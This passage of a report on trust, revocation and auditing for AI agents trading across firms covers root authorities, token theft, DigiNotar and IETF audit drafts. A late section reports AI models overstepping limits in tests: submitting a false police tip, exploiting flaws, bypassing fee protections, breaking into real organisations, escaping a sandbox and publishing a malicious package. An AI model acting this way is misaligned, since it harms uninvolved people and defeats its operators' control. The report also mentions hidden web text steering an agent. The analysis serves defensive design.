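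Russia has lost recognition in several systems, though the cryptography did not fail in any of them. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, foreign certificate authorities revoked or stopped renewing web certificates for sanctioned Russian banks. In March, Russia's digital ministry set up its own certificate authority and offered free certificates to Russian websites.

Yandex, the Russian technology company, added the new state root to its browser, but Chrome, Firefox and Safari did not. Customers who opened a bank's site in Chrome saw a security warning unless they installed the root themselves. Because a web root can certify any site's name, whoever controlled the Russian root could then impersonate foreign sites to those customers too. Browser makers had already blocked a root from Kazakhstan's government in 2019 for this reason, after the authorities used it to intercept people's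 traffic.

Something similar happened with payment cards when Visa and Mastercard suspended their Russian operations in March 2022. Their cards from Russian banks stopped working abroad but kept working inside Russia. After sanctions in 2014, the government had built a national system to process domestic payments, so the foreign networks no longer controlled them.

eduGAIN offers an example from a federation. Its membership log for January 20, 2023 records that eduGAIN removed two Russian federations, RUNNET AAI and FEDURUS, at the request of its Executive Committee. The log gives no reason. The date, eleven months after the invasion, makes a political one likely but doesn't prove it. Whatever the motive, one decision ended a route by which Russian researchers could log in to services abroad, and their universities' keys and signatures were as good as the day before.

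Any firm that relies on a shared trust anchor can lose its standing through no fault of its own. If the German federation expelled the Singaporean body, or a government ordered it to, every Singaporean supplier would lose its standing at once. The manufacturer and a supplier it has worked with for ten years can protect themselves with little effort by exchanging keys directly under their contract, but new suppliers would not have that fallback.

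### Whether a state will accept a foreign root

These cases support the prediction that no state will accept a foreign root for agents acting in its economy. If agents come to order goods, make payments and file customs papers, whoever controls the root can stop a country's companies from doing any of it. The operator's own government can order the operator to do this, through sanctions or its courts, so a state that relies on a foreign root gives another government power over its companies. Foreign governments used this kind of power against Russia's banks in 2022, and other states saw it happen.

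The prediction is too strong, because most states already depend on at least one shared system for names or identity. The details of three such systems suggest what makes this dependence tolerable.

| System | Who is at the top | What each state keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Internet names | ICANN, a nonprofit in California | Its own ending, such as .de or .sg |
| Electronic passports | Nobody: each state signs its own | Its own signing key and control of its border |
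| LEIs | GLEIF, a foundation in Switzerland | Its own company register and, for many, a seat on the oversight committee |

Internet naming is the hardest case for the prediction, since it has a single root and that root is in the United States. Until October 2016 the US government also approved every change to the root, which other governments resented for years. They accepted the arrangement because they valued the network more than their objection, and because national bodies ran the country domains. On February 28, 2022, Ukraine asked ICANN to revoke Russia's country domains, including .ru. ICANN refused two days later, saying its job was to keep the internet working. Russia had already passed a law in 2019 that provided for a national naming system as a fallback in case it was cut off.

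Passports work across borders without a shared root. Each state signs the chips in its own passports, and the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, sets the format and runs a directory of the states' keys. A border officer anywhere can check a German passport, but a valid signature doesn't oblige the country to accept the passport or admit its holder. Since the end of 2022, the EU has refused Russian passports issued in occupied parts of Ukraine, even if the chip passes every check.

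The LEI spread because the financial crisis had shown regulators that they couldn't tell which companies were on either side of a trade. Governments then made the code compulsory. Since January 2018, for example, EU investment firms have not been allowed to trade for a company without one. GLEIF answers to public authorities, and Marin and Castellani point out that its statutes also require it to be neutral among commercial and political interests. The code shows only that a company exists and who owns it, and this information comes mostly from the register in the company's own country.

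This record doesn't transfer fully to the vLEI. An LEI is a public entry that any regulator can copy, so a country that GLEIF cut off would still have the data. A vLEI depends on a live chain of keys that ends at GLEIF's. If GLEIF withdrew an issuer's authority, that issuer's customers would eventually have to find another issuer or lose their credentials. GLEIF is also subject to Swiss law because it is based in Basel, and Switzerland adopted the EU's sanctions against Russia in 2022. A cautious government might therefore require LEIs but refuse to let its companies' agents depend on the vLEI.

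The answer depends on what the root would control. A foreign root that decides which agents may trade, as OpenAgenet's Root does within its domain, would let its owner shut out a country's agents. States fear this power, and the prediction is probably right about that kind of root. A root that only confirms that a company is on its own country's register gives its owner much less power, especially if the country can fall back on the register.

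The passport model goes further and removes the foreign root. The German and Singaporean registers would each sign credentials for their own companies, and a neutral body would publish a directory of the registers' keys. The supplier's software would load the directory, and each government would decide what legal effect to give the entries. Coverage would be the weak point. Only about half the world's states take part in the aviation agency's passport directory, which opened in 2007.

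## Cutting off a compromised agent or anchor

A directory of registers' keys must also allow keys to be removed, and every level of credentials below it must allow revocation. If a thief copies the purchasing agent's private key, the supplier and the carrier will accept the thief's orders until the credential expires or their software receives notice that it was revoked.

### How a withdrawal reaches the receiver

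The oldest method is a revocation list. The issuer signs a list of the credentials it has withdrawn and publishes a new version every few hours or days. The supplier's software downloads the list and refuses any credential on it. The supplier can still check credentials when the issuer is offline, but its copy of the list is always somewhat out of date.

With a live status check, the supplier's software checks a credential with the issuer and gets a fresher, signed answer. But the issuer learns who is dealing with whom, which is one reason Let's Encrypt shut down its status service in 2025. The supplier also has to decide what happens when no answer comes. If its software accepts the agent anyway, a thief who can block the check can keep ordering.

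The OpenID Foundation working group's *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026) recommends that systems refuse in that case and warns against silently falling back on stored keys. Hood's rule for GLEIF outages is more flexible. It allows stored data up to a stated age, but the receiver must state beforehand which operations may rely on it. An attacker who makes GLEIF unreachable therefore gains no more than these limits allow. The supplier could, for example, accept a stored answer for a price quote but require a live one for an order.

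With short-lived credentials, the manufacturer doesn't have to tell anyone that it has cut off an agent. If the agent's credential expires every ten minutes, the manufacturer can just stop issuing new ones. For the same reason, the web's rules exempt short-lived certificates from having to be revoked. The OpenID Foundation's group recommends lifetimes of minutes for most agent operations, though its members have found companies storing agent tokens that last four months.

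The remaining way to spread the news is to push it. The OpenID Shared Signals Framework is a standard for sending security events from one firm to another. The supplier first subscribes to a stream of events from the manufacturer. When the manufacturer disables an agent, its server sends a signed message identifying the agent and the event, such as the end of a session. The supplier's software checks the signature and applies the supplier's own rules, which might cut the agent off immediately. The message can arrive within seconds, and one subscription covers all the manufacturer's agents. But the two firms have to set up the stream beforehand, so it doesn't protect a supplier the agent has only just found. Messages can also get lost, so a stream works best alongside credentials that expire soon.

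If a firm no longer trusts anything a partner or issuer has signed, it can remove that party altogether. This blocks undiscovered false credentials, but it also blocks all the genuine ones.

### Who can withdraw what

Any receiver can block an agent at its own gateway, but stopping the agent everywhere is harder. Reid and colleagues point out that a company that governs every agent in a system can stop one on its own, but loses that ability when other organizations' agents join. After that, who can act depends on the trust arrangement.

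| To cut off | Hierarchy | Federation | Web of trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | The firm that issued its credential | The firm that issued its credential | Whoever controls the agent's key |
| One firm | The issuer that certified it | Its industry body | Each firm that vouched for it, separately |
| An issuer or industry body | The root | The federation's operator | No central party; each receiver stops counting its word |
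| The anchor | Software makers or each receiver | Each member | Each receiver, since its own key is the anchor |

The principal can also revoke a mandate. If an outside purchasing service runs the agent and is slow to react, the manufacturer can withdraw the €50,000 authority without the service's help.

GLEIF can withdraw an issuer's qualification, but this protects the supplier only if the supplier's software checks for the withdrawal. Hood therefore requires receivers to confirm at each verification that the issuer is still accredited.

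In an OpenID Federation, an authority can withdraw its support for a member by no longer signing statements about it. The last statement stays valid until it expires, which would take up to a week with the one-week lifetime in the standard's example. A supplier that collects the chain of statements itself would notice the missing one sooner. If it accepts chains that agents attach to their requests, a thief can attach the last one from before the withdrawal, so the supplier should collect the chain itself before large orders.

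The OpenID Foundation's group wants a kill switch that stops one agent without affecting the employee it works for or the firm's other agents. This is impossible if the agent logs in with the employee's password, because changing the password locks out the employee too.

### How many calls get through

The exposure is the number of calls a thief can make after the issuer has revoked the credential. In the worst case it is

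calls = call rate × the shorter of (remaining life, refresh interval)

The remaining life is the time until the credential expires, and the refresh interval is how often the receiver updates its information about revocations. For an agent that makes 600 calls an hour:

| Remaining life | Receiver's refresh | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | None | 600 × 24 = 14,400 calls |
| 1 hour | None | 600 × 1 = 600 calls |
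| 24 hours | Every 5 minutes | 600 × 5/60 = 50 calls |

The formula assumes that the issuer publishes a revocation immediately. In a status notice about an August 2024 revocation, DigiCert (2024) told customers to expect its revocation lists and status service to show the change within four hours. With a four-hour delay, the 50 calls in the last row become 2,450 (600 calls per hour × 4 1/12 hours). A receiver that checks every five minutes should also ask how quickly the issuer updates its answers.

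Agents can also be much faster. Okta, which sells identity software, puts their pace at 5,000 operations a minute, which would allow 25,000 calls between five-minute refreshes. Most calls do little harm, though. If only 6 of the purchasing agent's 600 hourly calls are orders, the supplier can check those 6 live and use stored answers for the rest. A thief could still read prices for a few minutes but not buy anything.

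Short credential lifetimes are a greater burden for agents that run for a long time. An agent that works on a tender for a full day needs 288 credentials if each lasts five minutes. A manufacturer with 500 such agents would issue 144,000 a day, or 100 a minute. Computers can easily handle this rate, but an outage of more than five minutes at the issuing service would stop all 500 agents. Longer lifetimes would let agents keep working through longer outages, but would also give a thief more time to use a stolen credential.

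A reasonable compromise is a one-hour credential that the agent renews every half hour, with receivers refreshing its status every five minutes. The agent can keep working through a short outage of the renewal server, as long as a separate server answers the status checks. This shifts work to the receivers, because ten suppliers would make ten times as many status checks as one, while the number of renewals stays the same.

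Each renewal also lets the manufacturer's system read the current spending limit, which would have prevented the $18,000 server purchase. But renewal must depend on something the thief doesn't have, such as a key locked in the agent's hardware, or he can renew the credential himself.

### Twelve days with stolen tokens

An intruder stole renewable credentials in the Salesloft Drift case. Drift is an AI chat agent, owned by the sales software firm Salesloft, that companies use to talk to potential customers. These companies gave Drift tokens for their own systems, such as customer databases hosted by Salesforce. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft: GitHub Account Breach Was Ground Zero in Drift Campaign*, the intruder had access to Salesloft's code repositories between March and June 2025, then entered Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens.

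The stolen tokens included refresh tokens, which a program uses to get new access tokens when the old ones expire, so short-lived access tokens would have given little protection. Most of the following dates come from *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, by Google's investigators Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025).

| August 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 | Thieves begin exporting data from Drift customers' Salesforce accounts |
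| 9 | They use other Drift tokens to read email in a few Google Workspace accounts |
| 20 | Salesloft and Salesforce revoke all of Drift's Salesforce tokens |
| 23 | The two companies notify Cloudflare, one of the affected firms |
| 28 | Google confirms the theft of the email tokens and has by then revoked them |

The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations. An agent that made 600 calls an hour from August 8 to 20 would make 172,800 calls, 12 times the worst case in the exposure table. The table covers only calls made after the issuer revokes, and faster status checks can't shorten the time before anyone notices the theft.

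Okta blames the lack of a standard way to pass a revocation from one organization to the next. Okta sells products for this purpose, so it has an interest in that explanation, and the dates support it only in part. Salesforce hosted all the affected databases, so one joint action on August 20 cut the thieves off from hundreds of firms. A central party that issues everyone's tokens can revoke them all at once.

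The explanation fits the email tokens better. They gave access to Google's systems, which the action on August 20 didn't cover, and they remained in place for up to eight more days. A shared signal could have alerted Google sooner, but someone would have had to send it, and Salesloft believed at the time that customers without a Salesforce connection were safe. Google first advised customers on August 28 to treat every token stored in Drift as potentially stolen. An agent platform could make that its standing rule, so that the theft of one customer's token triggers a warning about all customers' tokens.

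Revoking Drift's tokens also didn't protect the secrets in the exported data. The thieves searched the files for passwords and cloud access keys, and Cloudflare found that they had already tried to test a customer's Cloudflare token on August 9. According to The Record, Cloudflare searched the stolen data, found and replaced 104 of its tokens, and saw no sign that they had been misused. It couldn't start that search until it heard about the theft on August 23, three days after the revocation. Firms that depend on the same agent therefore need prompt warning even when someone else has already cut it off.

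### When the anchor itself fails

In the Drift case, the companies that revoked the tokens knew which ones to revoke, but the Dutch certificate authority DigiNotar did not know which certificates to revoke after its 2011 break-in. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) describes the break-in, which the security firm Fox-IT investigated for the Dutch government.

The intruder entered DigiNotar's outer network on June 17 and reached its certificate-issuing servers on July 1. He created his first false certificate on July 10. DigiNotar found false certificates on July 19, when staff repaired a routine test that compared the issued certificates with office records. It revoked the ones it found that day, then more on July 21 and 27, and concluded that it had contained the problem.

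DigiNotar had missed a certificate for Google's domains. On August 28 a user in Iran posted on a Google forum that Chrome was refusing to open Gmail. Chrome had an extra built-in check for Google's own certificates, so it rejected one that other browsers accepted. DigiNotar revoked the certificate the next day, 41 days after discovering the intrusion. By then an attacker had used the certificate to intercept traffic from about 300,000 internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran.

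Fox-IT found that the intruder had controlled all eight issuing servers and tampered with the logs stored on them. It counted 531 false certificates and could not rule out others. A revocation list can include only the certificates that the issuer knows about, so on September 1, on Fox-IT's advice, DigiNotar changed its status service to approve only certificates in its own records and treat all others as revoked.

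Even that was not enough, because the intruder could have made certificates with the same serial numbers as genuine ones, and a status service would have approved both. Nobody could rely on any certificate from the affected servers, so the only safe response was to stop trusting the whole authority. The Dutch government publicly withdrew its trust on September 3, and most browser makers that had not already done so followed.

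The removal hurt DigiNotar's honest customers, which included Dutch ministries. DutchNews' *Diginotar hack almost closed down government websites* (2011) reports that most government websites nearly went offline. *More on Microsoft’s response to the DigiNotar compromise* (Forstrom, 2011) announced that Microsoft would delay its update in the Netherlands for a week, at the government's request, so officials could replace certificates. Dutch users could install the update by hand sooner, but most of them probably didn't, so they were exposed for an extra week so that government services could keep working.

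If a root in a hierarchy fails like this, everyone below it loses their credentials. On the web, the failure can also harm organizations that don't use the authority, because an authority can sign for any name. Google, for example, had not requested a certificate from DigiNotar. GLEIF's system has one root, so if someone stole GLEIF's key and pre-rotation failed to contain the theft, every company with a vLEI would be affected. A break-in at one of the nine issuers would affect that issuer's customers and any other company whose LEI the thief chose to misuse.

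A federation can reduce the damage from a stolen key. If every receiver enforces name constraints, a thief with the manufacturer's issuing key can impersonate only the manufacturer's agents, so the supplier can drop the manufacturer and still trade with the other members. A thief with the German body's key can impersonate any firm that body certifies. The federation loses this advantage if someone steals its operator's key, because every chain ends there. A bridge or direct exchange of keys avoids that weakness because each member keeps its own anchor.

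In a web of trust, a stolen key might mislead one firm or hundreds. If a thief copies the key of Lena, the customs broker whom Dana trusts fully, Dana's software will accept any key he signs with it. Lena can publish a revocation, but Dana's software will find it only when it refreshes its copy of her key. Lena also can't warn everyone who relies on her, because each user sets trust values privately. The thief doesn't know who trusts her either, which limits what he can do.

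### When the revocation does the damage

DigiCert, one of the largest certificate authorities, had to revoke certificates in 2024 although no theft was involved. Since 2019, its system had sometimes left out the underscore required at the start of the random value that some customers used to prove control of a domain. DigiCert (2024) told customers that the chance of this causing a false match was practically negligible, but the web's rules required it to revoke a certificate within 24 hours if the domain check was faulty.

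According to heise's *DigiCert: Customer seeks to exchange certificates later and defends in court*, the fault affected 6,807 customers. *DigiCert: Delayed revocation of 1910322* (Rowley, 2024), the company's own report on Mozilla's public incident tracker, gives the sequence in universal time. DigiCert filed its first notice of the fault at 02:17 on July 29 and finished listing the affected certificates and writing to customers at 22:36. At 11:33 the next day it learned that one customer had gone to court. Alegeus, which runs benefits websites for US employers, obtained a temporary order against the revocation at 19:01, about 20 hours after DigiCert wrote to customers. At 19:52 DigiCert decided to allow delays of up to five days for customers who applied and had exceptional circumstances. The applications overwhelmed its staff, and on August 1 it extended the delay to everyone who had not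 finished replacing certificates. It revoked the last of the 83,267 web certificates on August 3.

Some customers had mistaken the warning email for a scam, and most still replaced certificates by hand. DigiCert had asked Google about a postponement before allowing one. Google's Chrome team replied that it had no authority to grant exceptions, because no single organization owned the rules, and that DigiCert was in the best position to weigh the risks. A customer who wanted to appeal could therefore only go to court.

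*Dealing with Temporary Restraining Orders* (2025), a set of slides from a meeting of the CA/Browser Forum, the industry group that writes the rules, summarizes both sides. Alegeus argued that revocation would cut off millions of people from their healthcare accounts, that a week's delay would harm nobody and that the mistake was DigiCert's. The counterargument is that the contract allowed immediate revocation and that the court had not seen all the contract documents. The slides also quote a warning that customers could use such orders en masse to get around security controls. This worry is reasonable, because an order that blocks the revocation of a stolen key could let the thief keep using it.

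Critics on the incident tracker suggested that DigiCert ban customers who sue. A DigiCert representative answered that the company probably couldn't restrict anyone's right to use the courts. He also opposed letting certificate authorities revoke certificates without a reason, because some had tried to use revocation to keep customers from leaving. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC-089* (2025) instead requires authorities to have a plan for mass revocations and test it every year.

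The same mistake would spread faster among agents, because push signals would carry it to every partner within seconds. If an issuer wrongly revoked the manufacturer's credential and took 20 hours to correct it, one agent making 600 calls an hour would lose 12,000 legitimate calls. An attacker who could send false signals could also stop a competitor's agents, so a receiver should accept a signal only from a party with authority over the agent it concerns.

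Governments can force a revocation too. DigiCert's customer agreement, as a critic quoted it on the tracker, lets the company revoke without notice if the US government adds the customer to a list of prohibited parties. An issuer's appeal panel could not overrule such an order. The manufacturer would have to challenge the listing, probably in an American court while its agents were out of service.

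Appeals against an issuer's own decisions are easier to arrange. In GLEIF's hierarchy, the manufacturer could complain to the issuer and then to GLEIF. A federation's members could write an appeal panel into their rules in advance. A web of trust has no central decision to appeal, so the manufacturer would have to persuade each receiver separately.

An anchor for agents should treat suspected theft and procedural faults differently, because a thief needs only minutes to act and an appeal takes days. If the anchor suspects theft, it could suspend the credential at once and lift the suspension after 24 hours unless it confirms the theft and gives its evidence to a reviewer. The general certificate standard includes a temporary hold of this kind, though the web's rules forbid it. For a procedural fault like the missing underscore, the anchor could give several days' notice and hear objections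 before acting. Attackers might still provoke false suspensions, but each would end within a day.

The anchor should also give a reason for every revocation. The supplier in Singapore would want to refuse an agent whose key a thief had copied. If the reason was a sanctions order from another country, the supplier could check whether the order applied in Singapore before dropping a customer of ten years.

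## Tracing an action and warning those affected

An anchor can give a reason for revoking a credential only after someone has worked out what happened. When an order passes through three firms, no single firm has all the records needed to do that.

### A freight bill nobody expected

Suppose the manufacturer's mandate lets its purchasing agent spend €50,000 on bearings and up to €4,000 on air freight. The agent orders the bearings, asks the supplier's sales agent to arrange the freight and passes on the €4,000 limit. Three days later the carrier bills the manufacturer €31,000 for a charter flight to Hamburg. Every credential was genuine, so no impostor was involved, and the firms have to establish which agent went over the limit.

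| Firm | What its records show | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | The head of purchasing's instructions, the mandate, the purchasing agent's messages, any change to the limit | What the sales agent asked the carrier for |
| Supplier | The order and the limit that came with it, the sales agent's messages, its call to the carrier | Whether the manufacturer changed the limit later |
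| Carrier | The booking request, the credential that came with it, the price | What the manufacturer wanted |

To join such records, the firms can start with the signed logs that Reid and colleagues propose, which keep each firm from secretly changing its records once a dispute begins. The logs must also tie every agent to a verified principal. Otherwise the firms could reconstruct the whole trail and find that it leads to an agent that belongs to none of them.

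The firms also need to know which entries concern the same order. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, propose giving each job an identifier that travels with every request, together with a reference to the event that led to it. They define separate records for interactions (what people and agents told each other), actions (what an agent did to an outside system), delegations (the handing over of authority), and authorization transitions (changes in what an agent may do).

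With these records, an investigator could work backward from the bill:

1. The carrier's action record shows that the sales agent booked a €31,000 charter at 14:07 on the manufacturer's behalf.
2. The event before it is a delegation record from 14:05, in which the purchasing agent allowed the sales agent to book freight for up to €4,000.
3. The manufacturer's interaction record shows that the head of purchasing set that limit and asked for delivery by Friday.
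4. The authorization transition records show that nobody changed the limit between 14:05 and 14:07.

The sales agent therefore exceeded its authority, and the carrier accepted the booking without checking the limit. The agent would have been within its authority if the manufacturer had originally allowed €40,000 and cut the limit at 14:08, a minute after the booking. Telling these two cases apart requires the three firms' clocks to agree closely.

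In Kühlewind and Birkholz's proposal, the carrier writes its record from the request it received and a separate service stores the records, because an agent's own log can't prove anything to a third party. In a simpler version, each firm runs its own store and sends copies of its records to the other firm over the connection they already use. The supplier would then have held a copy of the 14:05 record before anyone had a reason to alter it. For important actions, a firm could also register a fingerprint of the record in a public log, which would prove that the record existed at that time but not that it was true.

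### Where the trail breaks

The weakest point is the sales agent's call to the carrier. If the agent logs in with the supplier's ordinary access key, the carrier's log shows the supplier's name but not the manufacturer's limit. Sweeney (2026), an engineer who commented on the proposal on an Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) mailing list, asked for guidance on this problem, which arises whenever one step in a chain uses cookies or access keys. A delegation token may not help either. *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, points out that the rule against widening authority at each handover often depends on the issuer's own policy, in which case the carrier can't tell from the token whether the rule was followed.

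Without a shared identifier, the investigator has to match entries by time and price. This is feasible for one €31,000 charter but unreliable for an agent that makes 600 calls an hour.

A firm can also refuse to keep records. Kühlewind and Birkholz say that their design solves neither this problem nor collusion among all the operators. If the carrier had recorded nothing, the supplier could claim that its agent asked for ordinary freight and that the carrier upgraded it.

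Even complete records may not explain why an agent acted. Hidden text on a freight website might have steered the sales agent toward the charter. Only the supplier's transcript would show this, and the supplier may not want to share it because it also shows the lowest price its agent would accept. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest logging fingerprints of such content instead of the content itself, and encrypting the shared identifiers so that only a chosen auditor can read them. The encryption would also partly address the privacy objection to stable identifiers.

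Actions are hardest to trace where nobody issues identities. A log entry is evidence against someone only if an investigator can tie it to the agent that caused it. Reid and colleagues warn that on the open internet, an agent can cheat one firm and approach the next under a new name. They recommend that operators voluntarily label their agents' web requests and share incident reports, but an operator that intends to cheat will do neither.

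### The IETF's attempt at a standard

Kühlewind (2026) argued in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* that system logs, tracing tools and authorization systems each capture one part of an agent's work, but no common format links what the user wanted to what the agent did at another firm. She and Birkholz proposed in May 2026 that the IETF take up the problem. Kühlewind asked for a session that could lead to a working group.

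Others doubted that this needed a new group. In *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter* (2026), an exchange on an IETF mailing list, Thomas Fossati objected that the plan overlapped considerably with the work of existing groups, including those for login standards and for the identity of running software. His objection has some merit, because the design reuses those groups' work almost throughout and adds mainly the record formats and the shared identifier. The IETF declined the request on July 6, according to the history of Kühlewind's proposal.

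The session went ahead at the IETF's November meeting in San Francisco. The agenda excluded presentations of solutions and reserved 30 of the 90 minutes for open discussion of the scope and charter. Such a session tests whether people agree on a problem, and a standard usually takes years more. The architecture is still an individual draft with no formal standing, and it lists the record formats as work still to be done.

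Firms that want to trade through agents in 2027 can write a simpler version into their contracts. W3C Trace Context, a web standard, already provides a way to pass a job identifier from one system to the next. Kühlewind and Birkholz consider it a possible basis, though it would need fields for the agent's identity, its principal and its current authority.

### Who can demand the logs

A shared format doesn't require anyone to give others access to their records. In the freight case, the manufacturer needs to see the supplier's and the carrier's logs, and its power to demand them depends on its relationship with each.

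| Arrangement | Who can demand a firm's trading logs | What happens if the firm refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Direct contract | The other party, if the contract includes a right to audit | A claim for breach of contract |
| Hierarchy | Nobody in the hierarchy; the root can demand records only about how an issuer checked its customers | The firm keeps its credential |
| Federation | The operator or another member, if the rules provide for it | Suspension |
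| Web of trust | Nobody | Some firms may stop vouching for it |

The manufacturer probably has a contract with the supplier, but the carrier may have dealt only with the supplier's agent, so a contract covers half of the trail. A federation could cover all of it with one rule, since all three firms would be members and suspension would hurt a carrier far more than opening the records of one flight. But the operator has to be willing to suspend a large member, and the rule doesn't bind firms outside the federation.

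A court can compel any of them to produce evidence, but the process is slow. American courts give litigants broad access to the other side's documents, and a federal law lets those courts order an American firm to produce evidence for a foreign lawsuit. The manufacturer could use that law against the carrier while suing the supplier in Singapore. It couldn't if its contract sent disputes to private arbitration, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that the law doesn't cover private tribunals abroad. German courts can order a party to produce specific documents but don't allow a general search, so the carrier would have to know which documents to ask the manufacturer for.

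An order to hand over logs is useless if the firm has already deleted them. The EU's AI Act requires organizations that use high-risk AI systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, but an ordinary purchasing agent is unlikely to count as high-risk. Trading partners should therefore agree on a retention period themselves, and six months may be too short.

### Whether anyone answers

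A supplier that discovers a hijacked agent has to reach a person at the firm that runs it. eduGAIN, the network of university login federations, writes to its members' security contacts every year to test whether it can reach them.

In the round that began on November 25, 2025, eduGAIN sent messages to 61 federations at random times over a day. To respond, recipients had to follow a link and solve a simple sum, which showed that a person was reading the mail. According to eduGAIN (2025), 36 federations (59%) responded within seven days, compared with 75% to 86% in earlier rounds. Of these, 35 responded within a day, including 20 in under four hours. Germany's and Singapore's federations responded, but the British and Australian ones did not.

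The organizers suggest that the sum, which was new, might explain the drop, but say that this needs further investigation. The participant lists give this some support. In the 2022 round (eduGAIN, 2022), 38 of 47 federations answered. All 47 were included again in 2025, and 19 of them didn't answer, up from 9. The drop therefore didn't come mainly from inexperienced newcomers. An unexpected message that asks the reader to follow a link and solve a puzzle looks a lot like a scam, and a careful security team might well delete it, though a real warning from a stranger would look suspicious too.

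Vaghetti explains that a federation now faces suspension if it names no security contact. However, the test showed that naming a contact does not guarantee a reply. The organizers planned to contact the 25 federations that did not respond and find out what had gone wrong.

Individual universities and services can also adopt Sirtfi, the Security Incident Response Trust Framework for Federated Identity, which eduGAIN's incident team builds on. An organization that adopts Sirtfi declares that it keeps usable logs, has a security contact and will help other participants investigate. Sirtfi doesn't require an outside audit, but a participant that has never dealt with the organization can cite the declaration when asking for help.

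InCommon, the US federation, has rehearsed the procedure. *SIRTFI Exercise Working Group End of 2023 Report* (Lewis, 2023) describes a three-day exercise in which 16 organizations, including the US National Institutes of Health, handled simulated break-ins by two attackers. In a contact test beforehand, most replied within hours. During the exercise, some looked up a contact by the organization's name and reached the wrong security team, because large universities register several systems with different contacts. Only about half remembered to tell InCommon, although the exercise's planners noted that the federation could have worked out what had happened from separate reports.

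A trade federation should expect the same problem and give members one address for reporting incidents. The operator could then pass a supplier's warning to the carrier even if the two have never dealt with each other. The credential itself could include the right contact for that agent, so nobody has to search by company name.

### Agents that acted on strangers' systems

In 2026, several AI developers found that their agents had acted on outside systems during tests. The organizations that ran those systems had no contract or shared federation with the developers, and most did not know an agent had been there.

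On July 18, Anthropic had its Claude Haiku 4.5 model invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page had a form for sending Philadelphia police tips about unsolved murders, and the model filled it in. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) quotes the tip, which began "I may have information regarding this case" and claimed a sighting near the scene. The name and contact fields were blank.

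Anthropic notified the police on October 7, 81 days after Claude submitted the false tip, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police had not known about the tip. They searched their records and found that the site had marked it as spam and never forwarded it, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). No detective spent time on it, thanks to luck or a good spam filter. *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) reports the department's complaint that months had passed before anyone told it.

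The tip was one of several cases Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or bypassed a token or fee requirement that protected some data. Anthropic judged the impact minimal and told each government agency involved.

Earlier cases were more serious. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own security test runs and found that its models had broken into three real organizations, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic's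 *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a fourth break-in that the search missed. The *Incident Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute describes a similar case in the institute's own tests, involving sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organizations.

| What Claude did | When | When Anthropic found it or told those affected |
|---|---|---|
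| Broke into one organization | January | Found in August, everyone notified by September 9 |
| Broke into three organizations | From April | Found July 24, notified July 27; one not yet reached on July 30 |
| Sent a false murder tip | July 18 | Notified October 7 |

Neither of the two firms that Anthropic reached in July had noticed the break-in. In all of these cases, the developer's records led to the victim, and the victim's own logs would not have prompted an investigation. The January case also shows why six months of logs may not be enough.

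### What a credential would have changed

If the test software had signed its requests with a key registered to Anthropic, the police could have identified the company on the day the tip arrived. Loosemore notes that some cloud agents already sign their traffic. But somebody would have had to read a message in the spam folder and check the signature. A murder tip line also can't easily refuse unsigned messages, because frightened witnesses want to stay anonymous, and an agent that fills in the ordinary form looks the same as a witness.

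The credential would not have stopped the model, because Anthropic was the operator and the signature would have been valid. A mandate that allowed the agent to read pages but not submit forms might have stopped it, if Anthropic had enforced that limit in ordinary code outside the model.

Claude broke into systems that had weak passwords or required no login at all. A system that doesn't require a password won't require an agent credential either. In one run, Claude used a free email address to register at PyPI, a public registry of software packages, and uploaded a malicious package. The package ran on 15 real systems before the registry removed it about an hour later. Requiring every publisher to prove a legal identity would have blocked the upload, but it would also shut out volunteers who publish useful software under a pseudonym.

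Credentials would probably have helped Anthropic most. After the first search missed a case, the company widened it to about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review 9.2 million of them. If each test run had needed its own short-lived credential to reach any outside address, the gateway that issued the credentials would have had a list of the addresses. It could also have refused credentials to runs that were supposed to be offline.

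### Who has to report, and to whom

New laws require AI developers to report some incidents, but they were written with disasters in mind.

| Law | Who reports | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Large developers of the most advanced models | A state office | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred |
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Developers of the most advanced models | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
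| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The system's provider | The national supervisory authority | At most 15 days, 10 after a death, 2 after serious disruption of critical infrastructure |
| EU AI Act, general models that pose systemic risk | The model's provider | The EU's AI Office | Without undue delay |

The reporting deadlines in New York and California run from when the developer learns of an incident, so they don't shorten the months it can go unnoticed. Anthropic found the July cases and, three days later, told the organizations it had broken into. That is about as fast as New York's law would require, but the earliest of those cases dated from April.

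The thresholds are also high. California's law covers deaths or injuries caused by models that were stolen or out of their developer's control, catastrophic harm, and models that deceive their developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. A false tip in a spam folder or a €31,000 freight bill would almost certainly not qualify.

In the bearings order, the duty to report would fall, if on anyone, on the company that built the underlying model, which may not even know about the shipment. The supplier, whose agent made the mistake, would owe no report under these laws, and the manufacturer would have no right to receive one. Other rules cover some narrower cases. Under EU data protection law, for example, a firm must report a leak of personal data to its regulator within 72 hours and warn the people affected if the risk to them is high.

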